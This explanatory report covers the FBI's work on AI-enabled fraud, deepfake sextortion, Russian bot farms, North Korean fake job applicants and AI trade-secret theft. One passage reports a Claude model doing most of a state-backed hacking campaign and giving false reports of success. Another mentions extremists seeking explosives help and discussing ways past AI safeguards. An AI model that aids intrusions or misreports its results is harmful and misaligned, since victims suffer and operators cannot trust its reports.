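# The FBI's work on AI-enabled crime, deepfakes and AI security

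## The FBI's role and its warnings about AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the main investigative agency of the United States Department of Justice. It investigates federal crimes, including attacks on computer networks, and counters foreign intelligence threats inside the country. The bureau deals with artificial intelligence (AI) when someone uses it to commit a crime, when a foreign state misuses or steals it, and when the bureau's own staff use it. It does not regulate AI, so it does not license models or set safety rules for the companies that build them.

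The FBI speaks to the public about AI largely through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from anyone. The centre opened in May 2000. It has since received over 10 million complaints and now receives almost 3,000 a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The bureau looks for links between complaints, shares the complaints with its field offices and other law enforcement agencies, and can sometimes freeze stolen money. IC3 also publishes annual statistics and public service announcements (PSAs), which are short warnings that describe a criminal scheme and advise people how to avoid it.

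### How AI changes a fraud

The broadest of these warnings is the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public service announcement (PSA) issued on 3 December. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning from examples. The bureau's central point is that these tools reduce the time and effort it takes to deceive someone and remove the human errors that used to give a fraud away. The PSA groups its examples by medium, but they are easier to follow in the order a fraud unfolds.

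Fraudsters usually have to write to many people to find a target, often in a foreign language. With AI, one person can create large numbers of fictitious social media profiles, send messages faster and translate them without the mistakes that might alert a reader. AI can also tailor messages to their recipients, which the FBI's San Francisco office had warned about seven months earlier, on 8 May according to RWC Pulse, a local news site. Piedmont Exedra's *FBI warns against the ‘escalating threat’ of cyber criminals using AI* quotes the office describing phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other data) written for particular recipients in correct English. The office advised businesses to filter such messages, train their staff to verify requests and add a second login check to their accounts.

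Criminals use image generators to make profile photographs for false identities, forged driving licences, and fake credentials for police officers, officials or bank staff. They also generate pictures of celebrities endorsing counterfeit goods, and of disasters to solicit donations to bogus charities.

The fraudster then has to win the target's trust. The FBI describes criminals who send fake private photographs and videos to "prove" that an online contact is real, and others who use fake video to appear in live chats as a company executive or a police officer. The FBI also says that in investment scams, AI lets a group run thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to the person on the other end.

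Criminals may use a cloned voice, AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person, to get money from victims. They play a short clip in which a relative seems to be in trouble and asks for money at once, or they pose as kidnappers and use the clip to demand a ransom. Criminals have also used cloned voices to get into bank accounts. Other schemes take money through fraudulent investment websites with AI-written text and a chatbot that steers visitors towards malicious links.

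Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which caused the largest losses of any crime in IC3's 2025 figures ($7.2 billion), goes through all of these stages. It begins with a text message or a contact on a dating app and moves to a private messaging service. The victim meets supposed experts, puts money into a fake trading platform and watches invented profits grow. When the victim tries to withdraw, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, then disappear. According to the FBI, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Much of that labour goes into weeks of conversation with each victim, which is probably where AI saves the criminals the most work.

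None of these tricks depends on AI. The FBI notes that people have doctored audio and video for decades, but that many more people can now do it well. Making synthetic media is not itself a crime, but using it for fraud or extortion is. The December 2024 PSA lists methods but gives no figures for how often criminals use them.

### Sextortion with altered photographs

Sextortion means threatening to publish sexual images of a person to get money or more images. Criminals once had to persuade the victim to send a real picture first. In a public service announcement of 5 June 2023, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, the FBI warned that they no longer needed to. Criminals were taking ordinary photographs from social media, or capturing images during video chats, and turning them into explicit deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media in which a person seems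 to do something they did not). The bureau had noticed more reports of this since April 2023, and the victims included children.

Some criminals demanded money or gift cards and threatened to send the fakes to the victim's family and friends. Others used the fakes to demand real sexual images. Many victims did not know that the fakes existed until someone else told them. The FBI recommended making accounts private and regularly searching for one's own name and images, and it warned that criminals may share the pictures even if the victim pays. It also pointed victims to Take It Down, a free service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that helps remove sexual images of people who were under 18 at the time.

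IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the same centre. Of the 89,129 extortion complaints of all kinds that year, 1,764 (about 2 per cent) mentioned AI. Sextortion victims can recognise a fake more easily than most, since they know whether they posed for the picture, but the FBI says shame and fear often stop them from reporting the crime.

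### Impersonated officials

On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that since April someone had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. After some friendly conversation, the sender proposed moving to another messaging platform and supplied a link that gave the sender access to the target's account. The sender could then approach the target's trusted contacts under a name they knew. The FBI did not say which officials the sender had imitated (ITPro, *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*), and it did not immediately answer when asked how many people had received the messages (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*).

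The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated 19 December, traced the activity back to 2023, more than a year before the start date in the first warning. It also described a wider campaign, in which impostors had posed as White House staff, cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances.

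According to the December PSA, the impostor raised a subject the target knew well, such as trade negotiations, and almost immediately asked to continue on an encrypted service such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the impostor might bring up a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board, before asking for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to someone else, or an authentication code that would let the attacker copy the target's contact list. The cloned voice helps establish who is supposedly speaking, but the scheme relies mostly on ordinary flattery and persuasion.

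Fraudsters also impersonate the FBI itself. In April 2025 the bureau warned of scammers posing as IC3. In an update on 20 July 2026 it reported AI-generated videos on a social media platform in which a senior FBI leader appeared to urge fraud victims to file complaints on a fake copy of the IC3 website. Only the complaint form worked; every other link led back to the home page. The form collected each victim's name, phone number, email address, type of scam and amount lost, then issued a reference number and promised that someone would be in touch. In a second scheme, a victim said they would report the scammers to the FBI, and a fake FBI agent later contacted the victim through Facebook Messenger. IC3 has no social media accounts and never contacts complainants itself. If investigators need more information, an agent from a local field office or another law enforcement officer gets in touch.

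The most recent warnings came before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), issued on 15 October, lists four schemes:

- investment pools that promise a payout if a candidate wins
- bogus political action committees, the bodies that raise campaign money
- campaign merchandise that never arrives
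- messages telling people that they are not registered to vote, with a link to a page that steals their details

All four work without AI, and the PSA updates a similar one from 2024. The bureau's new concern is that realistic voices, images and messages make it harder to notice when someone is impersonating a candidate or election office. A day later, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks, warned election officials and campaigns about AI-written phishing, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). Both warnings describe what criminals could do, and neither says how many attacks have occurred. Doubt about what is real is also harmful. "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a security specialist who works with political campaigns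 said in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026).

### What IC3 counts as AI

The main official source on the scale of AI-enabled crime is IC3's report on 2025, the first year in which the centre recorded AI as a category. IC3 counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893,346,472, out of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. AI-related cases made up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses.

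"AI related" is a descriptor that IC3 adds to complaints that already have a crime type, such as extortion or identity theft. By the FBI's definition, it means that the information reported contains a reference to AI, so the label depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that AI makes fraud about twice as costly for the victim. The mean loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, against $20,699 overall. But investment fraud, in which victims lose far more than in other crimes, accounts for 19 per cent of AI-related complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints. IC3 gives each complaint no more than one crime type, so it is possible to take investment fraud out of both totals without counting anything twice. Dividing losses by complaints in the FBI's tables gives these averages:

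| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Mean loss, AI-related | Mean loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | $39,900 | $20,700 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Everything except investment fraud | 18,008 | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |

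Without investment fraud, the difference shrinks to about $1,400. The larger share of investment fraud alone explains roughly two thirds of the original gap. Victims of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, lost much more on average when they mentioned AI, though that average comes from only 135 complaints. Victims of romance and technical support fraud lost less when they mentioned it.

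Many complaints in the tables have no listed crime type, which could distort these averages. The types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496 complaints, leaving four in ten without a type. About a quarter of complaints overall also lack one. The gap is still small if these complaints are excluded along with investment fraud, with averages of about $18,200 for AI-related complaints and $16,700 overall.

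The total probably misses much of the AI that criminals use, because victims who never suspected a cloned voice will not mention one. AI is even harder to notice in a well-translated message. The FBI also thinks AI use is undercounted, based on its investment fraud figures. Victims connected AI with $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the bureau takes this gap as a sign that many did not realise AI was involved. That inference is weak, because the gap would be the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

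Complaints can also be wrongly counted as AI-related. Under the one-line definition, a complaint about a bogus "AI trading fund" would qualify even if the people behind the fund used no AI tools. Even when a complaint is correctly labeled, AI may not have caused the loss. IC3 records the victim's full loss, and nobody knows how many of the same victims would have paid if a person had written the script.

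DeltaPlex News' *FBI Warns of Rising Holiday Scams Driven by AI* reported that IC3 received more than 9,000 AI-related complaints in the first seven months of 2025. Compared with the full-year figure, that implies about 1,300 a month through July and 2,700 a month afterwards. Criminals may have doubled their use of AI, but the rise could also have come from changes in labelling, since IC3's analysts can revise labels after a complaint comes in, or from victims growing quicker to suspect AI as warnings spread.

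Complainants aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39 per cent, close to their 37 per cent share of losses from online crime generally. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in distress are perhaps the most familiar AI scam, but the FBI puts losses to distress scams at just over $5 million.

### Code words, calling back and looking for flaws

The FBI recommends two kinds of checks. People can judge whether a voice or picture is real by checking for distorted hands, odd shadows or delays on the line, and by listening closely to tone and word choice. They can also verify the person's identity by other means, such as hanging up and calling a number they have found themselves, or using a secret word agreed with their family in advance.

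Looking for flaws is the weaker method, and the FBI has come close to admitting it. In December 2024 it told people to listen closely to tell a loved one's voice from a clone. In May 2025 it gave the same advice but added that the two "can sound nearly identical" and that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. It repeated both the advice and the caveat in December 2025 and July 2026. A person who follows the advice and hears nothing wrong may well end up more confident in a good fake than someone who never tried. The list of visual flaws also becomes outdated, since developers of image and video generators work to remove those flaws. In its October 2026 election warning, the FBI left out the list and told people to look up a political committee's registration and financial filings with the Federal Election Commission.

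Calling back can expose even a perfect voice copy, because the criminal may still be unable to answer the real person's phone. The method fails if the number comes from the criminal. Finding a genuine number takes some care. The FBI warns, for example, that sponsored search results for IC3 often lead to imitators. Replying to a familiar account is less safe than calling, because the campaign against officials aimed to take over such accounts.

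Asking for a code word tests whether a caller knows something that recordings of the person's voice would not reveal. This suits families, who can agree on a word beforehand, but is of little use to an official hearing from a cabinet member for the first time. Asking the caller a question can serve the same purpose without preparation. In 2024, a Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack this way, according to ITPro.

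Both of these checks work only when the criminal is imitating a real person whom the victim can reach. In much investment fraud, the adviser is an invented stranger, and calling back on the number the victim already has reaches the fraudster again. Investment fraud made up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses in 2025, so the FBI's best advice on deepfakes does little to prevent the largest category of losses. The older rule against sending anything to a person known only online or by telephone does apply. The FBI also tries to interrupt these frauds directly through Operation Level Up, an initiative against cryptocurrency investment scams. The FBI estimates that the initiative has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

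## Foreign states' use of AI against the United States

In late July 2023, senior FBI officials briefed reporters on the threats they expected from AI. Their main concern about foreign governments was theft. They said China was taking American AI technology and data to advance its own programmes and support its influence campaigns. China denied this, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The officials were also watching for foreign use of AI in the 2024 presidential election, but described it as something that might follow once a state had the technology.

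Most of the bureau's AI cases at the time involved ordinary criminals. An official quoted in CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* said ransom demands in a relative's name, invented identities and fraud against the elderly made up the largest part of the activity. Violent extremists had also tried to get AI tools to help them with explosives, and some had posted online about defeating the tools' safeguards.

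Within a year the FBI had a case of a state using AI against Americans, and the state was Russia.

### Meliorator, a bot farm on X

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department announced that the authorities had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The accounts belonged to a Russian bot farm, software that creates and runs false social media accounts in bulk. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* reports that an unnamed US agency had tipped off the FBI.

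A deputy editor-in-chief at RT, Russia's state-run news organisation, had organised the software's development. RT's leaders wanted ways to spread information beyond television. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023, an officer of the FSB, the Russian security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, some of them RT employees, had access to the bot farm.

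The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with a US military cyber unit and Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how the software worked. An operator first created a "soul", the developers' word for a false identity. The operator chose some of its characteristics, and the program filled in the rest, including location, political views and biography, before registering the account on X. The operator then assigned it "thoughts", which were automated actions such as liking, reposting or commenting. Operators could assign a thought to one soul or to a group.

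The accounts that did most of the posting had a photograph, a cover picture and a short political biography. Others had little more than a user name and were used to "like" existing posts. The most convincing accounts drew on data collected from the web, built up followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

To avoid detection, the software gave each persona an internet address that matched its supposed location and passed X's email verification without human help. The personas mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, where one more follower attracts no attention. They also avoided answering direct messages, which would have required a person to reply in real time.

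It is less clear how much of this was done with AI. The FBI says that AI generated the profile photographs, but the tool it names, Faker, is better known among programmers for filling test databases with invented names and addresses. The advisory describes the most convincing accounts as having "no AI-ties". It also says the software chose the topic and framing of messages to suit each persona, a task where a language model could have helped most. However, the four sample posts in the Justice Department's announcement were all videos, and three simply showed President Putin speaking.

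Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw a bigger change, arguing in *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* that AI could now write a divisive message, adapt it to different audiences and distribute it almost at once. She also called American defences "anemic", noting that work on the bot farm had gone on for two years before anyone seized its domains. The published evidence supports her complaint about the delay better than her account of what the AI could do.

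Nobody has published figures on how many people the bot farm reached. As of June 2024 the software worked only on X, though its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. X had suspended many of the accounts before the government acted, and it suspended the rest afterwards. The operators had registered accounts with email addresses from the two seized domains, so losing the domains made it harder for them to create new accounts.

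### Doppelganger's imitation newspapers

Two months later, on 4 September 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had seized 32 more domains. They belonged to a Russian campaign called Doppelganger, which copied the websites of real news organisations and filled the copies with propaganda. The Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two organisations at the same time.

The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), sworn by an FBI counterintelligence agent in Philadelphia, describes the operation. One site, washingtonpost.pm, copied The Washington Post's layout and logo and put a real reporter's name and photograph on invented articles. Its menu links led to the newspaper's real site. Fake American accounts posted links to the articles, and the operators bought social media advertisements to attract more readers.

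The agent used the operators' own records. Ilya Gambashidze, the founder of the Moscow public relations company Social Design Agency, had taken notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration. "They are expecting fake news from us every day," he wrote after one of them. From autumn 2023, his company planned a campaign for the US election to persuade Americans that their government should spend money at home instead of in Ukraine, with messages for voters in six swing states. The people who leased the domains used false names and layers of rented servers to hide their identities, but they mostly logged in during Moscow business hours.

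In this account, AI was used mainly to make advertisements. According to the agent, records from Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed the "apparent use" of AI to produce images and videos attacking US politicians. The pages that ran the advertisements had names such as "CNN California". The company behind the advertisements still paid for translation. It had at least 27 translation invoices, including one from December 2023, when AI tools could already translate a news article for almost nothing.

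The operation's effect on voters is as uncertain as Meliorator's. In an internal document, the company listed 15 publications about the operation, by news organisations, Meta and others, and took them as a sign that Western countries feared it. As a contractor, the company had an incentive to present publicity to its client as success.

In both cases, the government argued that people working for the FSB, or for Russians under US sanctions, had used American domain names illegally, and that paying for them from abroad was money laundering. Against Doppelganger, it also invoked trademark law, because the sites used newspapers' registered logos. With this approach, the government does not have to prove that a post was false, and courts do not have to judge political speech. But it works only when the operators buy something from an American company or copy a protected name.

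### What AI added in the 2024 election

In April 2024, before either seizure, the FBI issued a public guide warning about AI and the election with CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The guide described Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda made with generative AI, according to Nextgov's *Foreign adversaries using AI to push disinformation, crumble election process, US warns* (2024).

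ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, much of it meant to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and articles for imitation news sites, in English and Spanish. China had used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies had not seen it use AI to affect the election's outcome.

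They judged that AI had made these operations faster and somewhat better without transforming them. "Information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler," an ODNI official told reporters, as quoted by Michigan Public (2024). At the briefing, which FBI officials also attended, the official said that foreign states were behind in bypassing AI tools' restrictions undetected, building sophisticated models of their own, and getting the content to the right audience. The fakes were also less believable than one might expect, and detection tools often caught them, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses*.

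This judgement was about the quality of the fakes and reveals little about their influence. The officials would not discuss scale or impact, partly because measuring either would mean monitoring speech that the First Amendment protects. Bad fakes are also overrepresented in the evidence, because undetected ones are not counted. The remark about believability described the tools of 2024, so it is the part of the assessment most likely to be out of date.

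One of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign was a staged video, which did not need AI, in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. In the final weeks the agencies concentrated on exposing such material quickly. On 18 October FBI and CISA's *Just So You Know* warned of foreign disinformation, and ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) predicted more social media posts made or improved with AI. On 1 November a joint statement published by ODNI (2024) blamed Russian actors for a video that supposedly showed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia. According to OPB's *FBI warns fake videos impersonating the bureau are pushing false election claims* (2024), the FBI also disowned several videos that used its name, including one that falsely reported 9,000 complaints about voting machines.

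### The end of the Foreign Influence Task Force

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, created the Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 to investigate foreign operations aimed at US elections. Attorney General Pam Bondi closed it on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. She wrote in a memo, quoted by Latin Times, that more urgent work needed the resources, and that closing the task force would prevent "further weaponization" and stop prosecutors from misusing their freedom to choose cases. The new priorities were drug cartels and transnational organised crime, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. Bondi also narrowed criminal enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register. The Justice Department also disbanded a team that seized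 Russian oligarchs' assets, Fortune (2025) reported.

Critics objected that the threat remained. NBC's report, carried by NBC Connecticut, contrasted the decision with years of warnings from US intelligence agencies and noted that the order was on the fourth page of one of 14 memos. The Bulwark's commentary *Pam Bondi's Gift to Foreign Influence Peddlers* also criticized the decision.

Governments can reasonably differ on whether cartels deserve the staff more, which is one of the memo's two reasons. The other, the charge of "weaponization", fits the two large AI cases of 2024 poorly, since both targeted Russian operators and relied on sanctions and money-laundering law. Those laws are still in force, and the agent who swore the Doppelganger affidavit belonged to a field office squad. The FBI can therefore still bring such cases, but it has lost the team that specialised in them.

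The bureau's public warnings have also changed. In October 2024 it warned voters about foreign disinformation, but its October 2026 warnings about AI and the midterms dealt with fraud and phishing. This does not prove that it stopped investigating foreign influence, since counterintelligence work is mostly secret. Meanwhile, companies and outside researchers have taken over some of the work of exposing these operations. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, describes X's first public takedown in years, which targeted suspected Chinese accounts. She also criticises the effect of politicisation on research into the subject.

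### False job applicants and North Korea

States can also use AI to get a person hired by an American company. In June 2022, before the FBI had publicly linked the technique to a country, its *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* reported a rise in complaints about applicants who used deepfakes and stolen personally identifiable information (PII) to seek remote jobs, mostly in computing. Some of the jobs gave access to customer records, financial data or company databases.

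The deepfakes of the time were poor. According to the PSA, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hackers use deepfakes to apply for remote work and access sensitive data*, lips did not match the words, and a cough could be heard but did not show on the video. Background checks later showed that some applicants had used other people's identities.

By January 2025 the FBI was attributing such applications to North Korea, which sends skilled programmers abroad, or has them work from home, to earn money for the government. In a public service announcement that month, it said that these workers had used AI and face-swapping software in video interviews, and that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money to keep it private.

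The case of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whom a federal court sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, shows how the scheme works. North Korean workers applied for jobs under the stolen identities of real Americans. Companies that hired them sent laptops to Chapman's house, believing it was the employee's home. She kept the laptops running, an arrangement known as a laptop farm, so that the workers could connect from overseas while appearing to be in the United States. She also received their wages and passed money on. Agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023, and she had shipped another 49 devices abroad.

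The Justice Department counted 68 stolen identities and 309 deceived US businesses, including a television network and a carmaker. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company, roughly a few months of a programmer's salary. It began in 2020, before convincing face-swapping tools were easy to obtain, and relied mainly on stolen identities and a house in Arizona. AI can help an applicant look and sound like someone else in an interview, but a person still has to receive the laptop.

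That dependence on helpers inside the country gives the FBI places to search. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. One of the cases it announced involved the theft of export-controlled data from a California defence contractor, so an employer can lose much more than wages. The FBI advises companies to check identity documents carefully and do as much of the hiring as possible in person.

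### AI in computer intrusions

The FBI's early statements about AI and hacking were largely forecasts. Two days before the July 2023 briefing, Wray said that China could use AI and the data it had already stolen for "even more powerful hacking efforts." He predicted that attackers in general would soon have more sophisticated and adaptable tools. He cited a much smaller actual case, in which a criminal had used ChatGPT to write malicious code and then shown others how to do the same.

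In April 2025, Cynthia Kaiser, then a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, told The Register, a technology news site, that Chinese government hackers were trying AI at every stage of an attack. She said they did not succeed at every stage, and that AI had so far made them more efficient or a little faster. Intelligence officials had said something similar about AI in propaganda seven months earlier.

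In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to hack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model's output included false reports of success, so the hackers had to check it. The campaign was still much closer to Wray's forecast than to the modest gains Kaiser had described that spring.

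## Protecting AI research and AI systems

Foreign states also try to steal AI technology, which was the FBI's main concern about them in its July 2023 briefing. Christopher Wray discussed this threat at a summit on emerging technology and security at Stanford University on 17 October 2023. He said that the Chinese government wanted American AI because the United States led the field, according to a transcript from the Hoover Institution (2023), which co-hosted the discussion. He repeated his July warning that AI would strengthen China's hacking programme, which he called bigger than those of every other major nation combined. He also said that China recruited insiders at companies and used investments and joint ventures that looked harmless.

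The summit was the first joint public appearance by the domestic intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’*. The agencies released five principles for technology companies, which ThePrint lists as knowing the threats and securing the company's environment, products, partnerships and growth. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said making an average start-up as hard to spy on as MI5 would be "a false victory". A year later the five countries issued shared security advice for tech start-ups, according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024).

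### The Linwei Ding case

In the month of the summit, Google software engineer Linwei Ding incorporated a start-up in China called Zhisuan without telling the company. He planned to sell software that could link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer, and he told investors that his team needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

Ding had been copying Google's confidential documents since May 2022. The documents covered the systems used to train AI models, not the models themselves. They described the design of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card that moves data between them.

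The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security employee testified that this removed details, such as the author's name and the original folder, that the company's monitoring software relied on to recognise sensitive files. By spring 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

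Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed a smaller batch of uploads and called Ding, who was in China while an intern scanned his badge at the office. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his start-up at an investors' event in Beijing, The Wire China reported. Google then searched his older activity and found the rest of the uploads.

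Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Agents searched his home the next morning, and a week later they searched his online accounts, where they found the files. They also questioned him, but the judge excluded the interview from the trial because the agents had not read him his rights and he could not reasonably have thought he was free to leave.

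On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used, sold or passed on the documents, and that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

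Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit. Theft of trade secrets requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. In a ruling covered by Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria explained that the government need not have ordered the theft or received the secrets. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count for economic espionage and 10 for theft of trade secrets.

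The espionage convictions failed because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023. He had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after forming those plans. At a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors called the uploads and the download one continuing crime. Judge Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as theft.

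On 20 August 2026 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). After the verdict, an FBI assistant director had said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government" and called the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but neither claim holds after the ruling.

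On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

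The State Department went further than the court on 19 October, when it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related partnerships, citing the FBI's investigation, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers those who benefit from a theft as well as those who commit it. At the trial, however, prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as another party Ding deceived. They said he had invented an email address for a Google vice-president and used it to give himself a reference.

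### Similar cases and the question of bias

Engineers took secrets to new employers in several earlier cases, most of them involving self-driving cars. FBI agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, who worked on Apple's car project, at San Jose airport in July 2018 as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 120 days. Weibao Wang, who worked on the same project, flew to China in 2018 on the day that agents searched his home. The Justice Department announced six trade secret charges against him in 2023 but could not bring him to court. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, before founding a company that Uber bought. He faced 33 charges, pleaded guilty to one and was sentenced to 18 months in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

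Levandowski's sentence was longer than Ding's or Zhang's, although his theft had nothing to do with China. That counts against the idea that courts punish Chinese engineers more harshly, though three cases are far too few to settle the question. Critics are more concerned about whom the FBI chooses to investigate. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018, prosecutors charged a series of academics of Chinese origin and lost or dropped many of the cases. Rights groups said the programme cast suspicion on people because of their ancestry. The department ended it in 2022, saying it had found no biased decisions but that the programme's name had created a harmful perception of bias.

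The objection came up again in Ding's case. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the charges if another country were involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors answered at trial that starting a business in China, or wanting China to succeed, is not a crime, and that they had charged Ding for taking technology that was not his. Chhabria later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The theft convictions support the prosecutors' answer. But the FBI's claim that Ding acted for China's government went beyond the evidence, and claims like that make other Chinese researchers fear suspicion.

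### The strike force and chip exports

The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to keep sensitive technology from hostile states. Prosecutors work with investigators from several agencies, including the FBI, which contributes agents and counterintelligence, and Commerce, which enforces the export rules. When the government first charged Ding in 2024, the FBI and Commerce were investigating the case and the strike force had coordinated the action, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

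The strike force's current status is unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the 2026 verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, credits the FBI but does not mention the strike force. The department may only have changed how it presents its cases, since the agencies can work together without a shared name.

The FBI also investigates exports of AI chips, which need a government licence if they are powerful enough and bound for China. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with sending advanced Nvidia chips to China without licences. Prosecutors alleged that their company, ALX Solutions, shipped goods through Singapore and Malaysia to hide their destination. The FBI investigated the case with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Export cases are easier to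 prove than economic espionage in one respect, because prosecutors must show where the chips went and that the defendants knowingly broke the rules, but not that they meant to help a foreign government.

### How the agencies share the work of giving advice

Prosecutors can act only after someone has taken the files or shipped the chips. To help organisations prevent attacks, the FBI and other agencies publish guidance on securing AI systems. Another agency usually drafts the document, and the FBI comments on it and adds its seal to show that it endorses the advice, a practice known as co-sealing.

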